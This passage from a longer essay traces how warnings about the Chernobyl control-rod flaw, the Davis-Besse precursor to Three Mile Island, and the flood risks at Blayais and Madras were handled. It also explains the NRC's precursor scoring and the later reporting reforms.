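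### The Kurchatov Institute's warning

The Kurchatov Institute had taken the flaw more seriously. In a letter of 23 December 1983, six weeks before Cherkashov's, its specialists described conditions in which a scram might add reactivity. Operators might cut the reactor to half power, for example after switching off one turbine. Xenon would then build up, the ORM would fall and the vertical distribution of power would become uneven.

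The specialists also thought that "a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations". Switching off a turbine was routine at a plant with two turbines per reactor, so their warning was much stronger than a general remark about rods in unusual positions. They also identified the conditions that the commissioning tests had not covered.

The recommendations that followed were to redesign the rods, analyse transients and accidents using the rods' measured behaviour, and limit the number of fully withdrawn rods in the meantime. The Shteynberg commission believed these steps might have prevented the Chernobyl accident. That is a reasonable judgement about the redesign, but the temporary limit would have helped only if the designers had set it below 150 rods.

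### Why 150 rods was the wrong limit

The proposed limit would have required only 61 of Chernobyl Unit 4's 211 rods to be partly inserted, each just 0.5 metres into a 7-metre core. By length alone, this equals 61 × 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 4.4 fully inserted rods. The Shteynberg commission estimated that the limit would have allowed an operational reactivity margin (ORM) of 3 to 5 rods, well below the existing minimum of 15. The ORM on the night of the accident in April 1986 was probably between 6 and 8 rods, so operators could have met the new limit with an even lower margin.

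Inserting a rod half a metre was also too little to remove the water. A standard rod at that depth still had 0.75 metres of water beneath its displacer, and the 150 withdrawn rods would each have had the full 1.25 metres. During a scram, all of them would have pushed water out of the bottom of the core at the same time.

Even this weak withdrawal limit never entered the operating procedures, and the IAEA advisers concluded that it had apparently been "forgotten". NIKIET did not lengthen the joints, adopt film cooling or carry out its own proposal for an experimental rod with a 7-metre absorber. On 28 December 1984 an interdepartmental council approved measures to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with safety rules, but the expert commissions that drafted them had ignored some of the reactor characteristics that mattered in the 1986 explosion.

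### How April 1986 met the conditions

The test at Unit 4 was meant to show whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after a loss of electricity. Staff should have tested this before the reactor entered service in December 1983. They had tried versions of the test in 1982, 1984 and 1985, and planned another for the shutdown that began on 25 April 1986.

The operators began reducing power at 01:06, with an ORM of 31 rods, and reached half power before 04:00. As xenon accumulated, the calculated ORM fell to 13.2 by 07:10, although the program had left out 12 automatic control rods. At 13:05 they disconnected one of the two turbines. The reactor was now in much the same situation that the Kurchatov Institute had described.

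At 14:00 Kyiv's grid controller asked the plant to postpone the test, and the reactor stayed at half power into the night. The xenon slowly declined, and by 23:10 the ORM had recovered to 26. The operators then resumed the power reduction. At 00:28 on 26 April, while they were switching from one automatic control system to another, the thermal power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30, and investigators have not established exactly why.

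Xenon built up again. The operators withdrew more rods to overcome it and got the power back to 200 megawatts by about 01:00, well short of the 700 planned for the test. Engineers at the Smolensk plant later calculated from Chernobyl's magnetic tapes that the ORM at 01:22:30 was 8 rods. The second Soviet group put it at 6 to 8. The operators did not have the 01:22:30 value when they started the test.

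The cooling water was also entering the core only about 3°C below its boiling point, with all eight main pumps running instead of the usual six and the reactor at such low power. A small rise in power could therefore produce a lot of steam in the lower part of the core, where the water columns under the rods were.

### The last minute

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the remaining turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with it, and over the next 35 seconds the total flow through the reactor fell by 10 to 15 per cent. The slower flow produced slightly more steam, but the automatic controls could handle that, and the Shteynberg commission found no increase in power during this period.

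At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Nobody has established why. The operator may have been responding to something the instruments did not record, or ending the test as planned.

The rods descended at about 0.4 metres a second, so they took about three seconds to push out the 1.25-metre water columns. At 01:23:43 alarms signalled that power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds later another alarm indicated high pressure around the fuel channels, a sign that at least one had burst. The operating log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

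One of Cherkashov's two conditions was missing at the start. Nearly all the rods were at the top, but the neutron flux was not concentrated towards the bottom. It had two peaks, the upper one larger, because heavy xenon poisoning in the middle had separated the core into an upper and a lower part. According to the IAEA advisers, the displacers could therefore start a runaway in the lower part whatever the flux distribution had been before. Cherkashov's description of the danger was too narrow, and the Kurchatov Institute had been right to suspect other dangerous situations.

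Later calculations suggest that reactivity fell slightly during the first second and then began to rise. Power moved into the lowest 2 metres or so of the core. The fuel there boiled the surrounding water into steam, and the positive void coefficient spread the local surge through the core. In Japanese experiments, similar fuel began to disintegrate when it held about 220 calories of heat per gram and blew apart at 320.

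Fragments of hot fuel then met the water directly, and several channels burst. The commission estimated that severe damage to three or four fuel assemblies was enough to destroy the reactor. Steam lifted the plate above the core, jammed the rods about halfway down and broke open the cooling circuit. As water throughout the core flashed into steam, the full void effect could occur.

### What 30, 15 and 7 rods would have done

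Calculations made after the accident compared the effect of a scram at three values of the operational reactivity margin. With about 30 rods, a scram quickly introduced strong negative reactivity. With 15, the legal minimum, it introduced less than 1 β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, close to the actual value, reactivity stayed positive for the first eight seconds, which is about how long the reactor took to be destroyed.

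The operators had let the ORM fall below the limit, but they could also have reached a similar state while following the rules. The Shteynberg commission described a reactor at full power with an acceptable ORM of 26 rods. If a fault made the automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts, xenon could reduce the ORM to below 15 rods within about an hour. The procedures then required an immediate shutdown, which could have caused the same accident.

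How much of the surge came from the rods remains uncertain. Three Soviet computer models gave peak powers of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level, and none reproduced the alarms that went off after three seconds. In 1990 NIKIET argued that the rod effect alone could not have damaged the fuel and that something else, such as a disturbance in the pumps, must have contributed. NIKIET, which had designed the rods, had an interest in this conclusion, but the models were too uncertain to rule it out.

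The commission replied that small errors in the starting conditions made a large difference. In one set of calculations, varying the initial power distribution by 20 per cent changed the increase after 6.5 seconds from 31-fold to 64-fold. The Kurchatov Institute also examined 13 proposed causes, including sabotage and hydrogen explosions, and found that only the displacers were consistent with the plant's recordings.

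The plant's own account, Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, likewise names the emergency shutdown as the direct trigger. This is the best-supported explanation, although a separate disturbance may have added to the surge. Responsibility for the accident is a separate dispute. The official Soviet version of 1986 mainly blamed the operators, but V. P. Volkov, a reactor safety specialist at the Kurchatov Institute, had told his director on 1 May, five days after the explosion, that the rods and the void coefficient were to blame.

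### Changes within six weeks

Less than a month and a half after the explosion, the authorities announced changes to the remaining RBMKs. The simplest was to reset the switches that stopped the rods at the top of their travel, so that all except the shortened rods stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. That left only about 5 centimetres of water below each displacer and almost eliminated the positive scram effect. The change required no new rods and was a stricter version of what NIKIET had proposed in 1984.

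Other changes were almost as simple. The authorities doubled the minimum ORM from 15 rods to 30 and had the plants calculate it every 5 minutes instead of every 15. They restricted the use of the main pumps below 700 megawatts, and later made this level the lowest power for steady operation. They also announced that they would add 30 absorbers to each core, later increased to 80 or more, to make the void coefficient less positive.

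The extra rods and absorbers required richer fuel, and the authorities eventually raised the enrichment from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Resetting the switches would not have fixed the void coefficient, which left the reactor vulnerable to a burst pipe or a pump failure. But it would have removed the design's most perverse flaw, that an emergency shutdown could itself start a runaway reaction, and engineers could have done it at any time after the 1983 tests.

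The permanent repairs took longer. Engineers modified the drives so that full insertion took 12 seconds instead of 18, added the separate fast shutdown system and put an ORM display for operators on the control panel. They also replaced the rods with a new design that had a longer absorber and left no water column at the bottom of the core. Cherkashov had proposed a design change to eliminate that water column in February 1984.

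## How inquiries after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed the handling of warnings

A reactor accident in the United States also followed a sequence engineers had seen before. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the signs. On 28 March 1979, much the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of Unit 2's core melted. American regulators afterward began to calculate how close individual events had come to damaging a core. The Soviet Union took five years after Chernobyl to produce an official account of what its engineers had known beforehand.

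### A warning that stayed inside the company

Babcock & Wilcox had supplied both American reactors. They were pressurized water reactors, which keep the water passing through the core under enough pressure to stay liquid. In the steam generators, heat from this water boils a separate supply, called the feedwater. A tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on the tank opens, and it should close again when the pressure drops.

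At Davis-Besse a false signal cut the feedwater to one steam generator, and the water in the reactor heated up and expanded. The relief valve opened nine times, according to the NRC, and then stuck open. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit started to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer. Operators used the pressurizer's gauge to judge how much water the reactor held, and it now showed a rising level even though the reactor was losing water. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they stopped the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water.

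After about 20 minutes they realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve in the same line. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so it had little decay heat, and the fuel survived. Three Mile Island's Unit 2 was close to full power. Its operators cut back the emergency pumps for the same reason, and more than two hours passed before anyone closed the equivalent valve. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, later defended the Three Mile Island operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

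Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognized the danger more than a year before the Three Mile Island accident. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, who had helped investigate the event, proposed telling every customer when it was safe to stop the emergency pumps. His colleague Bert Dunn argued for this again in February 1978, writing that at full power the same mistake would quite possibly have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The manager who dealt with customers worried that the new instruction might cause pressurizers to overfill, and he asked another department for its opinion. By March 1979 he had received no written answer, and the company had not sent the instruction to customers.

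The NRC, which regulates American nuclear plants, had investigated too. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, kept raising concerns about Davis-Besse and finally took them to two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

Engineers had noticed and analysed this precursor within five months, and the correction would have taken a page of instructions. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island because a question between two departments at Babcock & Wilcox was left unresolved. The company had no policy of withholding such findings, whereas at Leningrad a ministry had deliberately kept its findings from another ministry's staff.

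### How the NRC scores a precursor

In 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, a review group known as the Lewis committee recommended to the NRC that analysts study precursors with the same methods they used to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. After the accident, a special inquiry concluded that both the industry and the NRC had to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979.

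Plant owners must report certain events to the NRC. Specialists at the Idaho National Laboratory screen the reports and discard about 85 per cent. For the rest, an analyst takes a computer model of the plant, marks as failed whatever failed in the event, and leaves everything else at its usual failure rate. The result is the probability that the event would have ended in core damage:

P(core damage | event) = Σᵢ Πⱼ pᵢⱼ

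Each *i* is one path to core damage, and each pᵢⱼ is the probability of step *j* on that path, given the event and the earlier steps. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path and then adds the products.

Suppose a storm cuts off grid power while one of a plant's two diesel generators is disassembled for maintenance. All the numbers in this example are invented. The second diesel fails with probability 0.02. If it does, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core until the batteries run out, but the pump fails with probability 0.1. If the pump fails, workers have little time to restore power and fail with probability 0.5. If it runs, they have several hours and fail with probability 0.1. If the second diesel works, the electric cooling pumps all break down with probability 0.0001.

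| Path to core damage | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel fails, steam-driven pump fails, power returns too late | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.0010 |
| Diesel fails, pump runs until the batteries are empty, power returns too late | 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Diesel works, electric cooling pumps fail | 0.98 × 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | | 0.0029 |

On these numbers, about one such storm in 345 would end in core damage. In a real event of this kind in February 1996, Unit 2 of the Catawba plant in South Carolina lost grid power in a storm, and a faulty breaker kept one diesel generator from supplying its equipment for 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC estimated a similar probability of core damage for that event, 2 × 10⁻³, or one in 500.

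For a fault that no event has yet exposed, the calculation must also include the chance of such an event. Suppose the first diesel had been broken for three months without anyone noticing, and the chance of losing the grid in that time was 1 in 100. The probability that a grid failure would lead to core damage is about 0.00016 with two working diesels and 0.0029 with one. The fault therefore added 0.01 × (0.0029 − 0.00016), or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, to the probability of core damage over those three months.

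The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it adds at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, to the probability of core damage. At 10⁻³ a precursor becomes "significant" and the agency reports it to Congress. The precursor threshold can be higher than 10⁻⁶ for events that shut a reactor down, because analysts compare the event with a complete and lasting loss of normal cooling at the same plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives a probability of 6 × 10⁻⁶ for a March 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The fire did not count as a precursor because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

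Scores can also show where risk is concentrated. Two losses of grid power accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk from all 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024. The analysts also noticed that diesel generator failures had become more frequent, with 16 such precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record.

### What the arithmetic misses

The score can be far too low if the model omits a way for equipment to fail together. Suppose the two sound diesels in the example stand in the same basement, and one storm in 50 floods it. The chance of losing both rises from 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, to about 0.02. The probability of core damage in a storm then rises nearly 20-fold, from 0.00016 to about 0.0029. If the same water disables the steam-driven pump, the probability is about 0.01. An analyst whose model omits the flood would still report 0.00016, and the calculation would show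 no sign of the error.

For decades the NRC's models had gaps of this kind. Analysts mainly considered failures that began inside the plant's systems, unless an outside hazard had struck or the fault concerned a specific defence, such as a fire barrier. In 2018 they began including earthquakes in their assessments of all faulty equipment, and in 2020 they added high winds. Most of the models still don't cover internal fires, internal floods or both, so analysts have to judge those risks separately.

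A model can also leave out what operators do. At Davis-Besse, the emergency pumps worked, but trained operators switched them off. A model built on the assumption that working pumps keep running would have excluded that possibility.

The NRC eventually scored Davis-Besse at 10⁻³, just high enough to count as a significant precursor. Between that event and the accident at Three Mile Island, American plants had ten more significant precursors, eight of which scored higher. The highest score, 0.3, was for an event at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978, when faulty instruments led the operators to believe that a steam generator still held enough water. Had these scores existed at the time, a regulator following them strictly would have had good reason to put Davis-Besse well down the list. Kelly and Dunn recognised its importance by asking whether other crews would make the same mistake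 at full power, which a score for one event at one plant does not measure.

The programme's analysts send their analysis of each precursor to the plant's owner for a 30-day review and then publish it, so a warning no longer depends on one manufacturer's internal mail, as it did in the failure of 1978. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners insisted that the work remain independent of licensing.

### The account given in Vienna

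Soviet specialists explained the Chernobyl accident to foreign colleagues at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August 1986. The agency's safety advisers, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), wrote up the results the following week in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which became known as INSAG-1. The group praised the "frank and open presentation" and attributed the accident to a badly written test procedure and serious violations of basic rules. It wrote that operators had deliberately withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems.

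INSAG-1 covered part of the design problem. It explained that boiling added reactivity in the RBMK, that a rise in power tended to feed itself below about 20 per cent of full power, and that a rapid shutdown was hardly possible with the rods fully withdrawn. But the advisers did not know that the rods could initially raise the power, because the Soviet delegation had not told them. They also gave the minimum operating reactivity margin as 30 rods, a limit that the authorities introduced only after the explosion.

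The Soviet leadership had heard a more critical account on 3 July, more than seven weeks before the meeting. Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government's investigation, told the Politburo that the staff had grossly violated procedures but also that RBMKs were "potentially dangerous" by design. He called for a halt to building more of them. He held the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the reactor's chief design institute and the Kurchatov Institute partly responsible, according to the English version of the session record in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020). He also named two designers, Dollezhal and Yemelyanov, who in the commission's view had not examined the reactor's reliability critically enough. Officials at the session tried to shift the blame onto one another.

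The published excerpts do not show that Shcherbina described the rod flaw itself. But the Soviet authorities had already decided to keep the rods of the remaining RBMKs partly inserted, and specialists at the Kurchatov Institute had known the reason since 1983. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the omission in Vienna.

INSAG's working method made the omission easier. The advisers found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives, as they acknowledged in 1992. They had little time and depended on one source for nearly all their data. They also warned readers that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be correct in every detail.

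Analysts outside the Soviet Union found the gap by calculation. The data released in Vienna showed that power had peaked near the top and bottom of the core, where the fuel was less used and boiling therefore added less reactivity. Some analysts could not reproduce a surge as violent as the published one with boiling alone, so they looked for another source of reactivity and suggested the control rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect at another conference in Vienna in 1987, four years after the tests at Ignalina.

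### The verdict of 1992

The Shteynberg commission, appointed by the Soviet regulator, gave the first full official account of the earlier warnings in 1991. Shteynberg had become Chernobyl's chief engineer after the accident, so he knew the plant in detail and perhaps had some sympathy for its staff. But much of the commission's case rested on the designers' own letters and technical reports.

INSAG revised its verdict in light of this work. Its new report, INSAG-7, which the IAEA published in November 1992, dropped several of the accusations made against the operators in 1986.

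| Accusation in 1986 | INSAG's finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, although there should have been one |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system against the rules | The chief engineer could permit this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
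| They disabled protection against low water in the steam drums | They had not, and protection at a lower level remained in force |
| They let the operating reactivity margin fall too low | They had, but it was dangerous for reasons that they did not know |

INSAG wrote that the events of 1975 and 1983 had looked like potential precursors, that apparently nobody had analysed them thoroughly, and that designers, operators and regulators had "essentially ignored" what they were told. This criticism is fair about the failure to make repairs but too sweeping about the analysis, because the Kurchatov Institute had described the dangerous conditions quite accurately in December 1983. INSAG also thought that an independent safety review would surely have revealed the design faults. But the designers already knew of the most important ones by 1983, and Soviet reactor safety lacked an outsider with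 the authority to demand a repair or stop the reactors.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, wrote in his foreword that before Chernobyl the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island, including the need to evaluate operating experience systematically.

### What INSAG still held against the operators

The INSAG advisers still faulted the operators. When the staff could not bring the power back to the planned 700 megawatts, they changed the test on the spot and went ahead at 200. INSAG called this most reprehensible because the staff knew the plant was in a very different state from the one intended. It thought they should have stopped and had the change evaluated. The emergency cooling system had also been off for about 11 hours while the reactor ran at half power. INSAG took this as a sign of a careless attitude, even though it made no difference to the outcome.

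INSAG's third criticism was that nearly all the control rods were at the edge of the core, where they could not have reduced the power quickly even if their design had been sound. INSAG believed that any responsible operator should know this by instinct, but that was difficult to expect when the training and the rules did not support it. INSAG also found that the staff thought the reactor was safe with any arrangement of rods that satisfied the 15-rod limit, and that the procedures were poorly grounded in safety analysis.

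Anatoly Dyatlov, who had been in charge of the test and had served part of a ten-year prison sentence, rejected the revised verdict in Nuclear Engineering International. He argued that INSAG was still blaming people for the behaviour of a reactor that broke Soviet design rules. The operators had no instrument in front of them that showed the margin they were supposed to maintain, no rule prohibited running at 200 megawatts, and the reactor exploded after someone pressed the emergency shutdown button.

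Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this argument, but the evidence supports most of it. INSAG had dropped its claim that an operator's mistake caused the sudden fall in power at 00:28, citing among other things his statement that the control system had not worked properly. It was less persuaded by his point that no rule prohibited operating at 200 megawatts. The staff had settled for that level because they could not reach the planned one, which was a reason to stop even for people who knew nothing about the rods. INSAG has the better case on how the test was conducted, but Dyatlov's is stronger on the cause of the explosion, since operators could have reached a similar state without breaking any rule.

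### Sharing warnings between countries

The two accidents also led governments and plant owners to exchange more information. The Incident Reporting System, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA set up in the early 1980s, collects reports of events with lessons for other countries. Participation is voluntary, and each member state names a coordinator, usually at its regulator, who decides which events to submit. The full reports are confidential, which encourages candour but keeps outsiders from checking whether anyone has acted on them.

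Plant operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in 1989. Its members agree to report events to one another and help one another improve, and teams from other companies visit plants to review how they are run. WANO brought Soviet and Western operators into the same network, so an engineer at a plant like Chernobyl no longer depended on a rival ministry for news of events elsewhere. WANO keeps its reviews confidential and has no power to shut a plant.

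INES, introduced a year later, requires even less of participating governments. They agree to rate events and to inform the IAEA promptly of any that are rated Level 2 or above or attract international attention. They do not have to explain the technical cause in enough detail for another plant to look for the same fault.

Treaties created firmer duties. The Convention on Early Notification, adopted in September 1986, obliges a state to report an accident whose radioactive release could affect other countries. It would not have covered the Ignalina tests, which released nothing. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 comes closer to covering such warnings, because its members must have programmes for analysing operating experience and must ensure that the conclusions are acted on. Members report their progress at regular meetings, where other governments can question them. The convention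 sets no penalty for a country that leaves a known fault in place, and the national regulator still decides whether to order a repair.

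## The floods at Blayais in 1999 and Madras in 2004

On the night of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water over the dike of the Blayais plant in western France and disabled safety equipment at two of its four reactors. On 26 December 2004, the Indian Ocean tsunami flooded the pump house of the Madras plant in southern India. Neither flood damaged any fuel, but each stopped several pumps that were meant to back one another up. By 1999, plant owners and governments already had ways to share news of such events.

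### A dike that EDF knew was too low

Blayais stands on swampy ground beside the Gironde estuary, about 50 kilometres north-west of Bordeaux. Its builders set the ground level at 4.5 metres above the French reference sea level. After France adopted a flood rule in 1984, the plant gained a dike 5.2 metres high along the estuary and 4.75 metres high on the other sides. These figures come from *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (2007), by Vial and Rebour of IRSN, the institute that advises the French nuclear regulator.

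For a site exposed mainly to the sea, the 1984 rule defined the water level that a plant had to withstand as a simple sum:

Design water level = highest tide + thousand-year storm surge

A storm surge is a rise in sea level caused by wind and low air pressure. A thousand-year surge, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year, is about 2 metres on the French coast. The sum did not include the waves on top of the surge.

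In the late 1990s Electricité de France (EDF), which owns the plant, reassessed the site and found that the dike could not protect it in the worst conditions. EDF planned to raise the estuary side to 5.7 metres, but scheduled the work for 2002. The regulator, ASN, appears to have inspected Blayais for flooding and other outside hazards on 10 November 1999, less than seven weeks before the storm.

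EDF had therefore noticed and analysed the weakness before the flood, but had not yet made the planned correction when the storm arrived. However, another half metre of dike would probably not have kept the site dry. The waves that night were 1.5 to 2 metres high, and the dike's designers had not considered waves of that size combined with high water.

### How the water spread at Blayais

Winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour crossed the region that evening. At about 21:30 waves began washing over the northern part of the dike, nearest to Units 1 and 2. More water came in from the flooded marshes along an access road. About 100,000 cubic metres reached the area around the two units, but the water was shallow. Branches caught in the north-west gate showed that it had risen to about 30 centimetres there.

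The damage happened below ground. Trenches for cables and steam pipes crossed the site under metal plates and concrete panels that were not watertight. Water leaked in and ran into underground galleries, which nobody had sealed off from the reactor buildings. As the level in one gallery rose, the pressure burst a fire door into Unit 1's electrical building. From there the water flowed through gaps around pipes into the basement of the building that houses the fuel pool. It also crossed into Unit 2's adjoining electrical building.

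Unit 1 lost half of its essential service water pumps, which cool the plant's auxiliary equipment and help remove decay heat after a shutdown. Each unit had four of these pumps, in two pairs called trains, and any one pump could do the whole job. The water submerged both pump motors in Unit 1's train A, but train B kept running.

The flood also disabled all the low-head safety injection pumps and containment spray pumps in both units. Safety injection refills the reactor if a pipe breaks, and the sprays cool the building around it. No pipe broke that night, but neither unit had its normal protection against a large leak until workers repaired one pump of each kind per unit on 4 January. Some electrical switchboards failed too. Units 3 and 4 took in little water because their trenches and galleries had a different layout.

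The storm had already cut the 225-kilovolt reserve lines to all four units. Units 2 and 4 also lost the main 400-kilovolt grid and shut down automatically. Diesel generators supplied those two units until the main grid returned at about 22:20, so Unit 2 depended on its diesels for almost an hour while water was coming over the dike. Unit 1, where the flood did the most damage, kept its main grid connection.

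Floodwater and fallen trees blocked the roads until about 02:00, and additional emergency teams were called in at 03:00. The staff then had to find everywhere water was entering and pump out the flooded rooms, partly with equipment borrowed from local fire services. Very few of the plant's own drainage pumps could run on emergency power, according to the IAEA's *Detailed Description of Relevant Operating Experience*, an annex to its study of the Fukushima accident. A longer loss of grid power would have stopped most of them while they were still needed.

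### How serious Blayais was

Throughout the night the emergency feedwater system removed the decay heat by supplying water to the steam generators. It had two electric pumps and one driven by steam. Any one of them was enough, and none showed signs of failing. If all three had failed at Unit 1, the staff would still have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted, according to the IAEA.

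This estimate is evidence against the more alarming descriptions of the flood, such as a headline in the newspaper Sud-Ouest on 5 January 2000 that the plant had come very close to a major accident. Such an accident would have required several more failures, and the staff would have had time to respond. But the ten hours would have been less reassuring if the water had also reached the feedwater pumps or the switchboards that supplied them while the roads were still blocked.

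Officials rated the Blayais flood Level 2 on INES. A 1989 fault at the Gravelines plant, where workers had fitted the wrong screws to pressure relief valves, was rated Level 3, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry. The scale gave little weight to the fact that the screws affected one reactor, whereas the storm at Blayais threatened the whole site.

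The flood got attention in France despite its modest rating. EDF activated the national level of its internal emergency plan for the first time. In January 2000 Claude Birraux, a member of parliament, began a review for the parliamentary office that assesses technology, because he thought some recommendations could not wait for the experts' final conclusions. He found shortcomings in flood protection beyond Blayais, according to EPTA's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations* (2000), a summary from a European network of such offices.

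### The French and German reviews

From March 2000 EDF, ASN and IRSN re-examined flood protection at all 19 French nuclear power sites. They started from every way in which water might reach a plant, including heavy rain, rising groundwater and a burst cooling pipe, and reduced these to 13 phenomena and 21 hazards to check. For coastal and estuary sites, they added the missing waves:

New flood case = highest tide + thousand-year storm surge + hundred-year waves

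It is reasonable to add the surge and the waves together because the same storm produces both. The chance of both in one year could therefore be close to 1 in 1,000. If they were independent, it would be 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. On rivers, floods and gales are largely unrelated, so the reviewers combined the waves with a less extreme flood.

They found that water could cover the ground around the reactors at 10 of the 19 sites. Flooding or a storm could cut off grid power at 9 and isolate the staff at 8. At every site, debris could block the water intakes of several reactors at once, a danger that a flood on the Rhône confirmed in December 2003.

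EDF sealed the underground parts of the buildings that contained essential equipment and built or raised dikes and walls where necessary. All but two sites received a flood warning system with several alert stages, so that staff could close openings, fill tanks and shut the reactors down in time. EDF also rewrote its emergency procedures, which had generally been written for an accident at only one reactor. The new ones covered problems affecting every unit on a site, including a simultaneous loss of the grid and the heat sink.

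The review ended in 2007, and EDF had until 2014 to finish the construction it required. In 2011, after Fukushima, ASN reported in its *Complementary safety assessments* that the review had led to a high level of protection in principle, but that several sites were not maintaining their watertight barriers well enough. It also found cliff-edge effects, meaning that floods close to the levels in the new requirements could still cause a total loss of electrical power. EDF then had to protect its plants against more extreme floods. According to ASN, it had done so by 2017 at all the sites that needed the work.

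German specialists also responded, and by 2001 they had joined French colleagues in presenting a re-evaluation of flood protection in both countries. German reviewers had previously checked only whether a plant could withstand a chosen flood. The regulator later issued guidelines for estimating how likely a flood was to overwhelm the defences, which called for more analysis of more exposed plants (Berg, Frohmel and colleagues, 2007, *Safety Assessment of External Flooding Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*). It is unclear how much this change owed to Blayais.

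### The flooded pump house at Madras

The Madras Atomic Power Station is at Kalpakkam, on the coast near Chennai, and has two reactors of about 220 megawatts each. On the morning of the tsunami, Unit 1 was shut down for a long repair and Unit 2 was running near full power. Seawater reached the plant through a tunnel about half a kilometre long, from an offshore intake well to the pump house on land. When the sea rose, the water in the pump house rose too.

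The wave had taken more than two and a half hours to cross the Bay of Bengal. A tsunami travels at a speed of √(*gD*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *D* is the depth of the ocean, or about 620 kilometres an hour in 3,000 metres of water. The crossing took long enough that a reactor could have been shut down calmly before the wave arrived, but India had no tsunami warning system.

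*Tsunami of 26th December 2004* (Basu, 2005), by an engineer at the Indian regulator, describes what happened next. At 09:10 the water rose to about 1.9 metres above the pump house floor. By 09:14 all the pumps that cooled the turbine's condenser had stopped, along with all but one of the process seawater pumps, which cooled the rest of the plant. Without enough cooling, the condenser could not turn steam back into water properly, so the operators stopped the turbine. Pressure then rose in the reactor's coolant circuit, and the reactor shut down automatically at 09:15.

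The plant's separate emergency seawater pumps stood on the same floor and were also under water. The one surviving process pump cooled the plant while the operators brought Unit 2 to a cold shutdown by 10:20. That pump later failed because tsunami debris clogged the screen that filtered its water. The staff used the fire-fighting water system to cool Unit 1 and other equipment. Grid power never failed, but the staff ran the diesel generators as a precaution.

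No water entered the reactor or turbine buildings. By Basu's figures, the pump house floor was about 2.58 metres above mean sea level, and the water peaked at 4.46 metres, about 11 centimetres below the ground level of the main buildings at 4.57 metres.

The event received an INES rating of 0, "no safety significance", and Unit 2 restarted at the beginning of January 2005, about a week after the tsunami. Basu likewise described the effects on the plant as insignificant. That is accurate for the damage but misleading for the cooling system, because a single wave had disabled both the normal and the emergency seawater pumps, the last of them through the debris it carried.

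The tsunami killed people only outside the plant, about 60 in the employees' township and one at the construction site of a new reactor next door, where some 200 workers had to escape from a flooding foundation pit.

### Why India had discounted tsunamis

*DAE*, an article in the magazine Outlook India, quotes India's Department of Atomic Energy as concluding that "In India, tsunamis and seiches do not occur." (A seiche is a sloshing of water in a lake or bay.) L. V. Krishnan, a former safety director at the research centre next to the Madras plant, confirmed in an interview for Bhatt's *No tsunami effect on nuclear plant* (2005) that the plant's designers had not considered tsunamis. They had prepared for the worst cyclone instead. Krishnan said they thought the fault near Indonesia was too far away and had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake.

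India's nuclear regulator, the AERB, acknowledged in its earthquake guide that tsunamis had long struck the country's coasts, and suggested designing for heights of 2.5 to 3 metres. Its engineers knew of four tsunamis between 1881 and 1945, including one that reached about 1.5 metres at Chennai after Krakatoa erupted in 1883.

In *Design Basis Flood for Nuclear Power Plants at Coastal Sites* (2002), written long after the Madras plant was built, the regulator AERB told designers that tsunamis "need not be considered". It reasoned that Indian tsunamis reached about 2.5 metres and that the surge from a severe cyclone was always higher, so a plant built to withstand the cyclone would also be safe from the tsunami. A cyclone and a tsunami were also very unlikely to coincide, because their causes are unrelated.

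This was a reasonable way to choose the ground level of a reactor building, and it worked at Madras, but the argument had at least one factual error. Basu reported that engineers at Kudankulam, farther south, used the tsunami to set the ground level because the calculated cyclone surge there was lower than 2.5 metres.

More seriously, the regulator compared only the height of the water. The pump house floor was so low that a severe cyclone at high tide could also have flooded it. But a cyclone comes with a warning, as Krishnan pointed out, and operators can shut a reactor down before it arrives. The tsunami came without warning and clogged the last pump with debris.

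Krishnan also said that the plant could withstand about 6 metres of water and that the tsunami had been lower. If he was measuring from mean sea level, his figure is hard to reconcile with Basu's, because water at that height would be more than a metre deep around the main buildings.

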